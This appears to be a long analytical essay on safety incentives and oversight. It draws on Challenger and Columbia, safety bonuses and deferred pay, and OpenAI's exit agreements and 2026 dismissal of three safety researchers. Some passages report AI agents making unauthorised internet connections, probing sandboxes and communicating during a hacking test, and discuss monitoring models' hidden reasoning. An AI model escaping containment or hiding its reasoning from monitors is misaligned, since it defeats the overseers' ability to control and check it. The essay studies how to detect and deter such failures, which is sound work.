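Thiokol also had a veto in practice, which reviewers at AI labs often lack. Hardy had said that he would not go ahead without the contractor's agreement. But a veto is much less useful when its holder depends on the people asking for approval. The people who wanted the launch were Thiokol's customers, and Thiokol gave up its veto within a couple of hours.

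Each of the three conditions for a working gate failed at some point. The formal review covered the boosters, but the cold-weather objection came up 12 days later and was handled in a hastily arranged telephone call. The engineers detected the danger, but their warning went no higher than Level III. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to tell Level II, although a colleague had suggested it. Late that night he and Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, but only about launch-pad ice and the booster recovery ships. Nobody with authority over the whole launch heard the objection, so none of them could act on it.

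Extra levels make this kind of loss more likely. If each of three handovers passes on four out of five real concerns, only about half reach the person at the top (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The lower levels can also stop a launch themselves, so more levels are not always worse. At NASA, however, the lower levels had decided there was no reason to stop the launch.

The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior officials would have launched if they had known everything. That is probably right, though it rests partly on what those officials said after seven people had died. They also learned about the telephone call late. According to the Online Ethics Center, it was McDonald who told the Commission about the call.

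### Normalisation of deviance

The Commission mostly blamed managers at Marshall for keeping problems to themselves. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of Challenger ever since. In a 1996 study of the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that people at NASA and Thiokol had gradually stopped seeing the damaged seals as a serious problem, which she called the normalisation of deviance. It happens when an organisation accepts a departure from its own standards because nothing terrible followed, and then treats the departure as the new standard.

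The Commission's history of the seals fits this description well. According to its report, the original designers assumed that hot gas would never touch the rings. A test in 1977 showed the joint opening under pressure when it should have closed, and a Marshall engineer wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Two more warnings followed in 1978 and 1979. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned part of a ring. Marshall did not report this at the final review for the next flight. As the damage continued, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. By 1985 burned seals no longer counted as an anomaly, so staff didn't have to log them as one.

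Each safe flight was weaker evidence than it seemed that the damage was tolerable. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. But even if each flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38 per cent (0.96^24). Also, none of the 24 had launched with seals as cold as Challenger's.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers knew that the seals were dangerous and hid it, NASA needed stricter reporting rules and penalties for breaking them. If they thought the seals were fine, such rules would have done little, because NASA already required them to report critical problems and they didn't think this was one. The Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. It found that neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall believed the erosion was critical. But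 the people on the telephone call knew that Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching, and the gradual acceptance of damaged seals does little to excuse their not telling Aldrich.

On 1 February 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights too, and managers had come to regard the foam loss as acceptable.

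In this case the engineers suspected damage while the crew was still in orbit. A secondary account, bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry*, says they asked for satellite or ground-based pictures of the wing and were refused. If so, managers turned down pictures that could have confirmed the damage and forced them to make a decision.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident thought it was probably not a random event. The executive summary, as published by Spaceflight Now, gives NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists tight budgets, schedule pressure, and a habit of treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle when it was still experimental among the causes the board cited. Warwick, in Flightglobal, quotes the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, on "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and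 balances". The board also had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, and wanted NASA to create an independent engineering authority.

The board's agreement with Vaughan isn't an independent test of her theory, because she wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The second accident itself does support her theory, since a different part failed and the organisation had again grown used to the damage beforehand.

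### What carries over to AI labs

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers are repeating mistakes seen in Challenger, Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX and other disasters. They think the industry wrongly treats AI as too new for ordinary safety engineering. Their warning signs include companies that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews with no veto. They are sceptical of worries about hypothetical future AI, but their points about organisations apply whichever danger a lab is trying to prevent.

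They start from disasters and look for what went wrong, so they can't tell how many rushed and profit-driven organisations never had one. The list is a good guide to what a lab should look for, but it doesn't show how much each item adds to the risk.

The most useful lesson is probably that an organisation should decide in advance which concerns will stop the work. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to object doesn't help much if managers can argue about every objection from scratch, and that Thiokol's engineers had such permission. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team knew the person was playing a role.

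One proposal is to borrow the error budget from the technology industry. For example, a company may allow an online service to be down for 0.1 per cent of a three-month period, or about two hours. Once that time is used up, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. An AI lab could set a similar limit on containment failures. For instance, it could agree that a second unauthorised internet connection in a quarter stops all similar tests until someone outside the team has found the cause. This would also make it harder for staff to get used to escapes.

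Error budgets work partly because downtime costs a company money. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure will be necessary where safety conflicts with even a company's long-term interests.

AI labs can easily adopt NASA's usual burden of proof. OpenAI now expects staff to pause work after a serious alert unless they can show that it is false. This puts the burden on those who want to continue, where NASA normally put it and where Thiokol needed it on 27 January.

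Registration would partly work for AI labs. A lab can publish the required scores before it tests a model, so that it can't quietly adjust them to suit the result. It would also have to state how many attempts it will allow. If an unsafe model passes an unreliable test 20 per cent of the time, and the lab tests five slightly different versions and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). This is the same trick as measuring 20 outcomes in a clinical trial and reporting the best, and it is easier for a lab because another version of a model costs much less than another trial.

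But medical researchers need a journal to publish their work and often a public agency to fund it, and both can require registration. An AI lab usually doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. A lab that sets its pass mark in private can also change it in private, so it matters whether OpenAI chose its standard for GPT-6.1 Astra before or after it saw the scores.

AI labs also find it harder to notice that their standards have slipped. Thiokol's engineers could point to a temperature, and to a design in which gas never reached the seals. Kroll and colleagues note that AI systems often learn what to do from examples, without a written specification of each step. No design specifies how often a model should probe its sandbox, so a lab has no baseline for this week's count unless it records one early.

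Poor records make the problem worse. The Rogers Commission could read memos from 1977 and several inches of launch paperwork. Software tools automatically save every version of the code, but Kroll and colleagues say developers often record the reasons for their decisions haphazardly or not at all. An investigator at an AI lab might reconstruct exactly what a model did and still not know who decided it was acceptable.

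Finally, a shuttle launch had a date, and everyone knew when the last chance to object would come. Internal models that staff keep retraining have no such date, so a lab would need limits that always apply and someone with the authority to stop the work when a model exceeds them.

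## Bonuses tied to safety at Microsoft, in heavy industry and in banks

Someone with the authority to stop a project may also own shares that gain value if it goes ahead. Companies in several industries have tried to correct for this by paying people for safety as well as output. Microsoft made security a factor in its executives' bonuses in 2024, many American factories reward workers for avoiding injuries, and British regulators make banks hold back part of a banker's bonus for years in case problems emerge. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a difficulty that all these schemes face.

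### When the employer can measure only part of the job

Their model concerns a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In simplified notation, pay for two tasks is

w = s + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where w is total pay, s is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results on each task, and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards per unit of result.

Suppose an AI researcher has to get a model ready for launch and also look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The lab can easily measure her work on the launch, but it can hardly measure her search, because a researcher who reports no new dangers may have searched for weeks or not at all.

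She has limited attention, so effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. If she cares about her total hours but not how they are split, she puts every hour into the task that pays more, and divides her time only if both pay the same. But a reward for safety work would mostly depend on luck, so the lab can't usefully offer one, and b₂ is in effect zero. To get any safety work from her, the lab then has to set b₁, the reward for launch work, to zero too and pay a plain salary.

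Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a version of this for a homeowner who values a building contractor's courtesy and attention to detail but can't measure them. If those qualities are essential, a fixed fee works better than a bonus for finishing on time, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for many researchers, who presumably chose the field partly out of interest.

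Some reward for launch work can still make sense if that work takes less time from safety work. Suppose an extra hour on the launch is worth $100 to the lab but takes half an hour from safety work worth $150 an hour. Leaving aside the cost of risk, the best reward is $100 − 0.5 × $150 = $25 an hour. If safety work is worth $200 an hour, the best reward falls to zero.

The theory fits some patterns in ordinary business. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of her own investment, but a manager on commission could let it deteriorate at the company's expense. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her class the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

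Besides paying a safety bonus, an employer can reduce the competing reward or restrict what the worker may do. In the model, "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and they are most useful where good work is hard to measure. This is an argument for compulsory checks and release gates at AI labs. The employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on flatter pay. A lab could do this by giving its safety reviewers no launch bonus, though they would still have a reason to approve launches if they owned shares in the lab.

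### A bonus against a share price

In a hypothetical lab, an on-time launch adds $80,000 to the value of a researcher's shares, and she can meet the date only by skipping a check. The lab pays a $30,000 safety bonus, which she loses if someone finds out, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. Skipping the check therefore costs her 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 on average and earns her $80,000.

This bonus would be too small to deter her even if the lab caught every skipped check, because she would lose $30,000 and keep $80,000. A clawback can be much larger. If the lab can take back $1 million in shares, skipping the check stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 8 per cent, because 8 per cent of $1 million is $80,000.

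The example exaggerates the temptation for most staff, since one researcher rarely decides a launch. If skipping her check makes an on-time launch only five percentage points more likely, she gains $4,000 on average, which is less than her expected loss of $6,000, so the penalty is enough to deter her. An executive who sets the launch date has far more influence over it and usually owns far more shares. A modest safety bonus could therefore work for junior staff but have almost no effect on the people who make the final decision.

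People also care about not harming others. If the researcher would give up $75,000 to avoid endangering users, skipping the check costs her the equivalent of $81,000 in all, and the small bonus is then enough to persuade her to do the check.

Large clawbacks have their own drawbacks. If an honest researcher faces a 1 per cent chance of wrongly losing $1 million, she loses $10,000 on average, and the risk may bother her more than a certain loss of $10,000 would. The lab has to pay her extra to accept the risk, or she may leave. A severe penalty also gives anyone who has already made a mistake a strong reason to hide it.

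### Security in Microsoft's bonuses

Microsoft gave security its own category in its top executives' bonuses for the fiscal year from July 2024 to June 2025. In August 2024 it made security part of every employee's performance review. Security here mainly means protecting the company's systems and customers from hackers, which covers only part of safe AI research, such as preventing the theft of a model.

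Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), the document it sends shareholders before their annual vote, explains how the board set the pay of Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Windows Central gives his salary as $2.5 million, and his target bonus was three times that. Multiplying the target bonus by the published weights gives the dollar amount for each part.

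| Part of Nadella's pay | Target value | Result, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for revenue and operating income (70% of the bonus) | $5.25 million | 117% |
| Bonus for security (10%) | $0.75 million | 140% |
| Bonus for products, customers and stakeholders (10%) | $0.75 million | 160% |
| Bonus for culture (10%) | $0.75 million | 155% |
| Stock award | $50 million | Depends on revenue growth and shareholder returns over three years |

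The security part paid about $1.05 million. Windows Central puts his total pay for the year at $96.5 million, so security accounted for about 1.1 per cent of it.

All the business measures behind the stock award tracked revenue growth. Revenue from Xbox content and services had a weight of 15 per cent and was worth $7.5 million to Nadella at target, ten times as much as security. His pay fell by nearly $6 million the following year, to $90.6 million, and Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the drop to falling Xbox revenue. The drop was more than five times what he would have lost in 2025 by scoring zero for security.

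The 140 per cent figure is the board's own judgement of its chief executive. The board credited him with assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the company's Secure Future Initiative, making progress on all six parts of the programme, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals with cybersecurity. This is mostly evidence of effort. Customers would also want to know whether serious breaches became rarer or less damaging.

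Microsoft describes the pay of five executives, and the board scored all of them generously, between 140 and 157 per cent, on the part of the bonus that includes security. If good scores are this common, an executive has little reason to fear a bad one.

We can't credit any improvement in security to the bonus. Microsoft says it changed the formula to emphasise the Secure Future Initiative, so the programme already existed, and there is no version of Microsoft without the bonus to compare it with. A better test would track a few fixed measures, such as how long staff take to repair serious flaws, starting before 2024, and compare the results with those of similar companies that didn't change their bonuses.

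The bonus could still have a larger effect than the money alone would. The directors now have to discuss security every year and defend their score in public, and a chief executive may worry that a poor score will damage their reputation. But when security conflicts with a faster product launch, nearly all the financial incentive is still to launch faster.

Microsoft also has a clawback policy, which lets it recover executives' pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts. An executive who honestly underestimated a security risk would probably keep the money.

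Listed American companies have to publish how they set their top executives' pay, but private companies don't. This makes it much harder to find out whether a private lab such as OpenAI pays its leaders for safety, or how such a payment would compare with the value of their shares.

### Transocean's safest year

On 20 April 2010 Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing the worst offshore spill in US history. Gilbert and Tracy (2011) report in *“2010 Safest Year In Company History” Says Transocean* that the company claimed its "best year in safety performance" in its pay report for that year, and that its executives received two-thirds of their target safety bonus. Safety counted for 25 per cent of the bonus formula. The chief executive's total bonus was $374,062, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

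Transocean based its claim on its rate of recordable incidents and its "total potential severity rate", which was supposed to reflect how serious incidents could have been. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, objected that these statistics ignored the 11 deaths. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pressed Transocean to explain how it calculated both figures and how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared.

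An incident rate can improve in the year of a disaster even if it includes every death, because it counts a death the same as a broken finger. If a company's 20,000 workers suffer 200 recordable injuries in a year, its rate is 1 per 100 workers. If 11 workers die in an explosion the next year but 30 fewer suffer other injuries, the total falls to 181 and the rate to about 0.9.

The injury rate is also a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. Insurance Journal reports that a presidential commission blamed the explosion on decisions by Transocean, BP and Halliburton that saved time and money. Executives who want a better injury rate will get crews to wear gloves and hold handrails, which may prevent injuries but won't make a blowout any less likely.

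The formula cut the executives' safety bonus by a third, but it took outside pressure to correct the rest. After widespread press coverage, they said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, as Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

A company could avoid the embarrassment by cancelling the bonus after any major disaster. That would be fairer, but it would hardly change anyone's incentives. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent and careful management halves it, an executive with a $1 million safety bonus gains only $5,000 a year on average by being careful, because she would collect the bonus in almost every year anyway. To encourage care this year, the company has to tie the bonus to something more frequent, such as minor injuries, and it usually relies on workers to report those.

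### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether safety rewards discourage workers from reporting injuries in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Rate-based schemes reward workers for a low rate of reported injuries, while behaviour-based schemes reward particular actions, such as suggesting a safety improvement. ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012) cites a 2010 survey in which an estimated 22 per cent of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones. A quarter had at least one kind, so about 11 per cent had both.

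A bonus scheme based on injury rates rewards a fall in reported injuries, whether or not fewer people are hurt. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and workers report 80 of them. The company introduces a bonus, and the next year it receives 56 reports. It can't tell from its records whether injuries fell to 70, with workers still reporting 80 per cent of them, or stayed at 100, with workers reporting only 56 per cent.

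GAO interviewed 50 experts and industry officials, and some thought that bonus schemes based on injury rates may discourage reporting. According to Insurance Journal (2012), several experts thought the risk of underreporting was greatest when an injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is fairly large. Group rewards could make this worse. If one report costs each member of a 20-person crew a $500 bonus, the injured worker loses $500 and his colleagues lose $9,500 between them.

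GAO found little research on the question, and its warning rests mainly on the judgement of the people it interviewed. The danger is plausible, but its size is unknown.

According to GAO, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, uses employers' injury records to decide where to enforce its rules. A scheme that hides injuries could therefore also keep inspectors away from the factories that need them most.

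Rewarding safe behaviour suits AI research better than rewarding low incident counts. On 27 June 2026, responders at OpenAI traced a security alert to agents that were communicating during a hacking test. A bonus for having few incidents would have penalised the testing team for that discovery, while a bonus for investigating alerts could have rewarded it. If a lab pays for reports, people can file trivial ones. The lab could limit this by rewarding completed explanations of what went wrong, which take more work to fake.

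### Injuries when profits are close to target

Pay can also affect safety in companies without a safety bonus, because managers under pressure to meet a financial target may spend less money or time on safety. Stock analysts forecast the profits of listed companies, and investors react badly when a company falls short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether more workers get hurt when a company barely meets the forecast.

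They used OSHA's injury data for individual workplaces. Their summary, reprinted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), lists a sample of 868 companies and 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year. The sample excludes financial companies and regulated industries.

According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured in companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 in other companies. In a company with 10,000 workers, that is roughly 46 more injuries a year. The injury rate was still 5 to 15 per cent higher after the researchers controlled for other differences.

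Companies that missed the forecast and companies that easily beat it both had lower injury rates than those in between. That pattern is hard to explain by financial trouble alone, which should have caused the most injuries at companies that missed, or by rapid growth, which should have caused the most at companies that easily beat the forecast. It suggests that managers who were close to the target pushed to reach it. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as training or maintenance, at the companies with more injuries.

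The study is observational, so companies that narrowly meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The data include only the injuries that employers recorded. If managers under pressure also discouraged workers from reporting injuries, the true difference is larger than the study found.

Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. Those companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. Attention from analysts may therefore make a company safer in general, even if a forecast that is just within reach makes it more dangerous for a while. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the pay clauses. Companies may have added them because of a stronger interest in safety that also reduced injuries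 by other means.

For AI labs, the nearest equivalent of an earnings forecast is probably a launch date or a funding round. A lab could look for the same pattern by checking whether staff skip more tests, or leave more alerts open, in the weeks before a launch date they can barely meet. Microsoft executives' bonuses included a revenue goal, and in the 2025 fiscal year the company reached 99.5 per cent of it, close enough for a little more revenue to matter. Nothing suggests that anyone cut corners on security to close that gap, but Caskey and Ozel's results give a reason to check when a company is this close to a target.

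### Bank bonuses held back for years

A banker can earn a large bonus this year from loans that go bad in five years. By then she may have spent the money or changed jobs, and the bank would have to pursue her to recover it. Deferral makes recovery easier because the bank doesn't pay part of the bonus until later. The idea is the same as the $1 million clawback, but the bank still holds that part of the money.

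Britain requires banks to defer bonuses for "material risk takers", meaning staff whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set these rules and relaxed them on 16 October 2025.

Until then, banks had to spread deferred pay over at least seven years for certain senior managers and at least five for other risk takers. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* records that the PRA first proposed five years for the senior managers and four for the others. It later chose four years for both groups, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Senior managers can now also receive the money in equal parts from the time of the award, instead of waiting three years for the first payment.

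The regulators also reduced the amount that banks must defer. Banks must now defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of anything above that, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Previously they had to defer 60 per cent of the whole bonus once it reached £500,000.

The combined effect is large for a senior manager who has a £1 million bonus and receives the deferred part in equal yearly payments, as fast as the rules allow.

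| Time since the award | Still unpaid under the old rules | Still unpaid under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Two and a half years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| Four and a half years | £360,000 | Nothing |

Under the new rules, a bank can still withhold a good deal of pay if a bad decision comes to light within a year or two. After five years it has nothing left to withhold and can only try to recover money it has already paid. Which set of rules is better therefore depends partly on how long banking mistakes usually stay hidden.

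The regulators tightened one part of the system in exchange. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* says the rules strongly encourage banks to link bonuses more closely to failures in risk management, and to consider how well each senior manager has dealt with the PRA's priorities. This could make banks more willing to withhold pay, although the rules encourage these steps rather than require them.

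It is too early to judge the effect. A&O Shearman notes that banks with calendar performance years don't have to apply the rules until January 2026, so most won't award their first bonuses under the compulsory rules until 2027. Any bad loans that helped earn those bonuses may not come to light for years after that.

The earlier system would have been easier to study. A banker whose bonus rose from just under £500,000 to just over it had about £100,000 more deferred, so researchers could have compared the later decisions of bankers just below and just above the threshold. They would have had to check whether banks were deliberately keeping bonuses below it. Under the new rules the deferred amount rises smoothly, which is fairer to bankers but means researchers can no longer make this comparison.

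Banks may also apply the shorter period to unpaid bonuses from earlier years. A manager who made a risky decision in 2023, expecting to wait until 2030 for part of her bonus, may receive the money sooner, before the consequences appear. People who expect the rules to loosen have less reason to be careful. An AI lab could shorten its own clawback period without a regulator's permission, and it would then have the same problem.

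A lab would also have to set the deferral period according to how long a problem could take to surface. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach within ten days, so even a one-year deferral would have covered the decisions that led to it. A hidden fault that passes from one model to its successors could take much longer to surface.

A lab that is alone in deferring bonuses also risks losing staff to rivals that pay immediately. British banks face this problem with competitors abroad, but at home the rules apply to all of them. Researchers who are confident in their work might not mind waiting for their money, so the lab could end up with more careful staff. It could also lose careful people who need the money sooner to buy a house.

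## Equity, exit agreements and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Pay that a lab holds back for years also makes it expensive to leave. Researchers at the leading labs usually receive a large part of their pay in shares, and someone who resigns over a safety problem, or is fired for raising one, loses any unvested shares. OpenAI once asked departing staff to promise silence or risk losing even the shares they already owned. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, and they still disagree with the company about why.

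### What it costs to object

A hypothetical researcher owns $2 million of vested shares and will receive another $1.5 million over the next three years if she stays. If objecting to a launch raises her chance of dismissal by four percentage points, she loses $60,000 on average (0.04 × $1.5 million). If she resigns, she loses all $1.5 million. If the lab can also cancel the vested shares of anyone who criticises it after leaving, resigning and speaking out could cost her $3.5 million. These figures exclude her salary.

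A researcher who quits loses the same unvested shares whether she leaves on principle or for a better job. A rival that hires her may replace them, but nobody will if she leaves the industry to warn the public. Vesting therefore discourages a public resignation more than a move to a competitor, although no one designed it to.

Vested shares discourage criticism a little even without an exit agreement, because a researcher who holds them still owns part of the company. If she held $2 million in shares and her warning cut the lab's value by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000.

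The best-known researchers have less to fear from annoying an executive, because they can find another job within days. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition between labs has pushed pay for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars and won them favourable vesting schedules. The engineer on call when an alert arrives probably couldn't find another job as quickly.

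### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company in future.

The news site Vox reported in May that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

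Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any company document and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit agreements, released most former staff from it, and told them it would not cancel their vested equity.

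Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity offers limited reassurance, because the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet without being carried out. If nearly everyone signed and then stayed silent, the company had no one to punish.

The secrecy was less stable, because anyone who refused to sign could disclose the terms. If each departing employee had a 2 per cent chance of refusing, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 50 would refuse (1 − 0.98^50). But refusing was expensive, and outsiders learned about the terms only after someone was willing to bear that cost.

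Transformer counted eight people known for safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, did criticize the company publicly. He had led its work on controlling very advanced AI, and he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". We can't tell how many others would have spoken if the agreement had never existed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

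Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that, by his account, staff must stay six months before their shares vest. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios notes that researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

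Coxon gave up money, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. That seems unlikely to have motivated him, since he criticised OpenAI too.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Curi's summary, which says he "publicly blasted" Anthropic's safety practices, is much harsher than what he said. His resignation is evidence of what one well-placed researcher expected, not of Anthropic having broken a rule.

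Coxon's case shows that vesting doesn't stop everyone, but not how many people with the same worries wait until their shares vest and then leave without speaking up.

### The weeks before the three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on making OpenAI's models safe. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, with co-authors from several labs. They wanted labs to agree not to build models that do more of their thinking where nobody can read it.

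The fullest account of the dismissals is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report from later in October. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Curi gives the date of the dismissals, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* helps date the statements that followed.

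| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Korbak is the technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. He talks to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal |
| By August | Balesni and others draft a proposal against models with hidden reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets first |
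| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a new technique that reveals less of its thinking |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access" |
| Late September | OpenAI's security team, looking for the source of the leak, asks the three to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses them in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. |
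| 7 October | A research leader tells staff that OpenAI "strongly" agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter |
| 8 October | Balesni publicly calls the dismissals "pretextual" |
| 9 October | OpenAI publicly alleges a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covers |

### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

OpenAI's first statement, which thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal, said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company told KJZZ's reporters at NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company alleging a "pattern of misconduct".

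OpenAI has consistently denied that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In the statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, its research leaders said they would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They did not identify the information or explain the further breach, and said they generally keep employment matters private.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

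| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through channels OpenAI hadn't approved | He followed the policies of the time, which OpenAI was still writing during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and senior people supported his contacts |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

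All three deny leaking the story about Astra. Korbak and colleagues add that they had no reason to leak it, because it hurt their effort to negotiate with other labs over limits on hidden reasoning.

The Wall Street Journal's later report connects these separate reasons to the leak inquiry. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him. The investigators found that Signal was set to delete messages automatically on some of the phones. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

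The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. That makes Wang's case harder to understand, because Wang says OpenAI gave her access as the reason for dismissing her. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the access, but it hasn't said what.

### Why the cause remains open

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thought the explanations looked like pretexts because the reasons differed. The differences are suspicious, but a single leak inquiry could also find different faults in three people. Wiblin noted that the Wall Street Journal had traced the dismissals to such an inquiry.

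The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. They left OpenAI unable to check what the researchers had told Greenblatt, which would worry any company looking for a leak. Korbak replied that they are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If, for example, 90 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of innocent staff use them, an investigator who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone was the leaker should raise that to only about 14 per cent after finding disappearing messages.

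*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by three whistleblower advocates, stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord on using outside evaluators. But OpenAI's security team had already questioned the researchers roughly a week before the dismissals, so the date is weak evidence of the motive.

OpenAI's history counts somewhat against it. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi notes that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly which action he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. If so, OpenAI had a reason to say less the second time, whether or not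 it had good grounds for the dismissal.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Korbak had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of other employees had signed a public call to slow AI development. OpenAI had tolerated these three for months, and it could have dismissed many others if it simply wanted to remove critics. That doesn't rule out a narrower motive, such as discouraging contact with METR.

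The motives for the dismissals may also have been mixed. The leak was about how readable Astra's reasoning was, which was both a trade secret and the subject of the researchers' safety work. A security officer looking for people who had discussed it with outsiders would naturally find the people trying to get other labs to agree on a limit. Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people.

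OpenAI could help settle this by showing which written policy applied in August and when each researcher broke it. It would also help to know whether OpenAI punished staff who, for reasons unrelated to safety, used Signal with outsiders. If many of them kept their jobs, the researchers' account becomes much more likely.

### Why colleagues may fall silent either way

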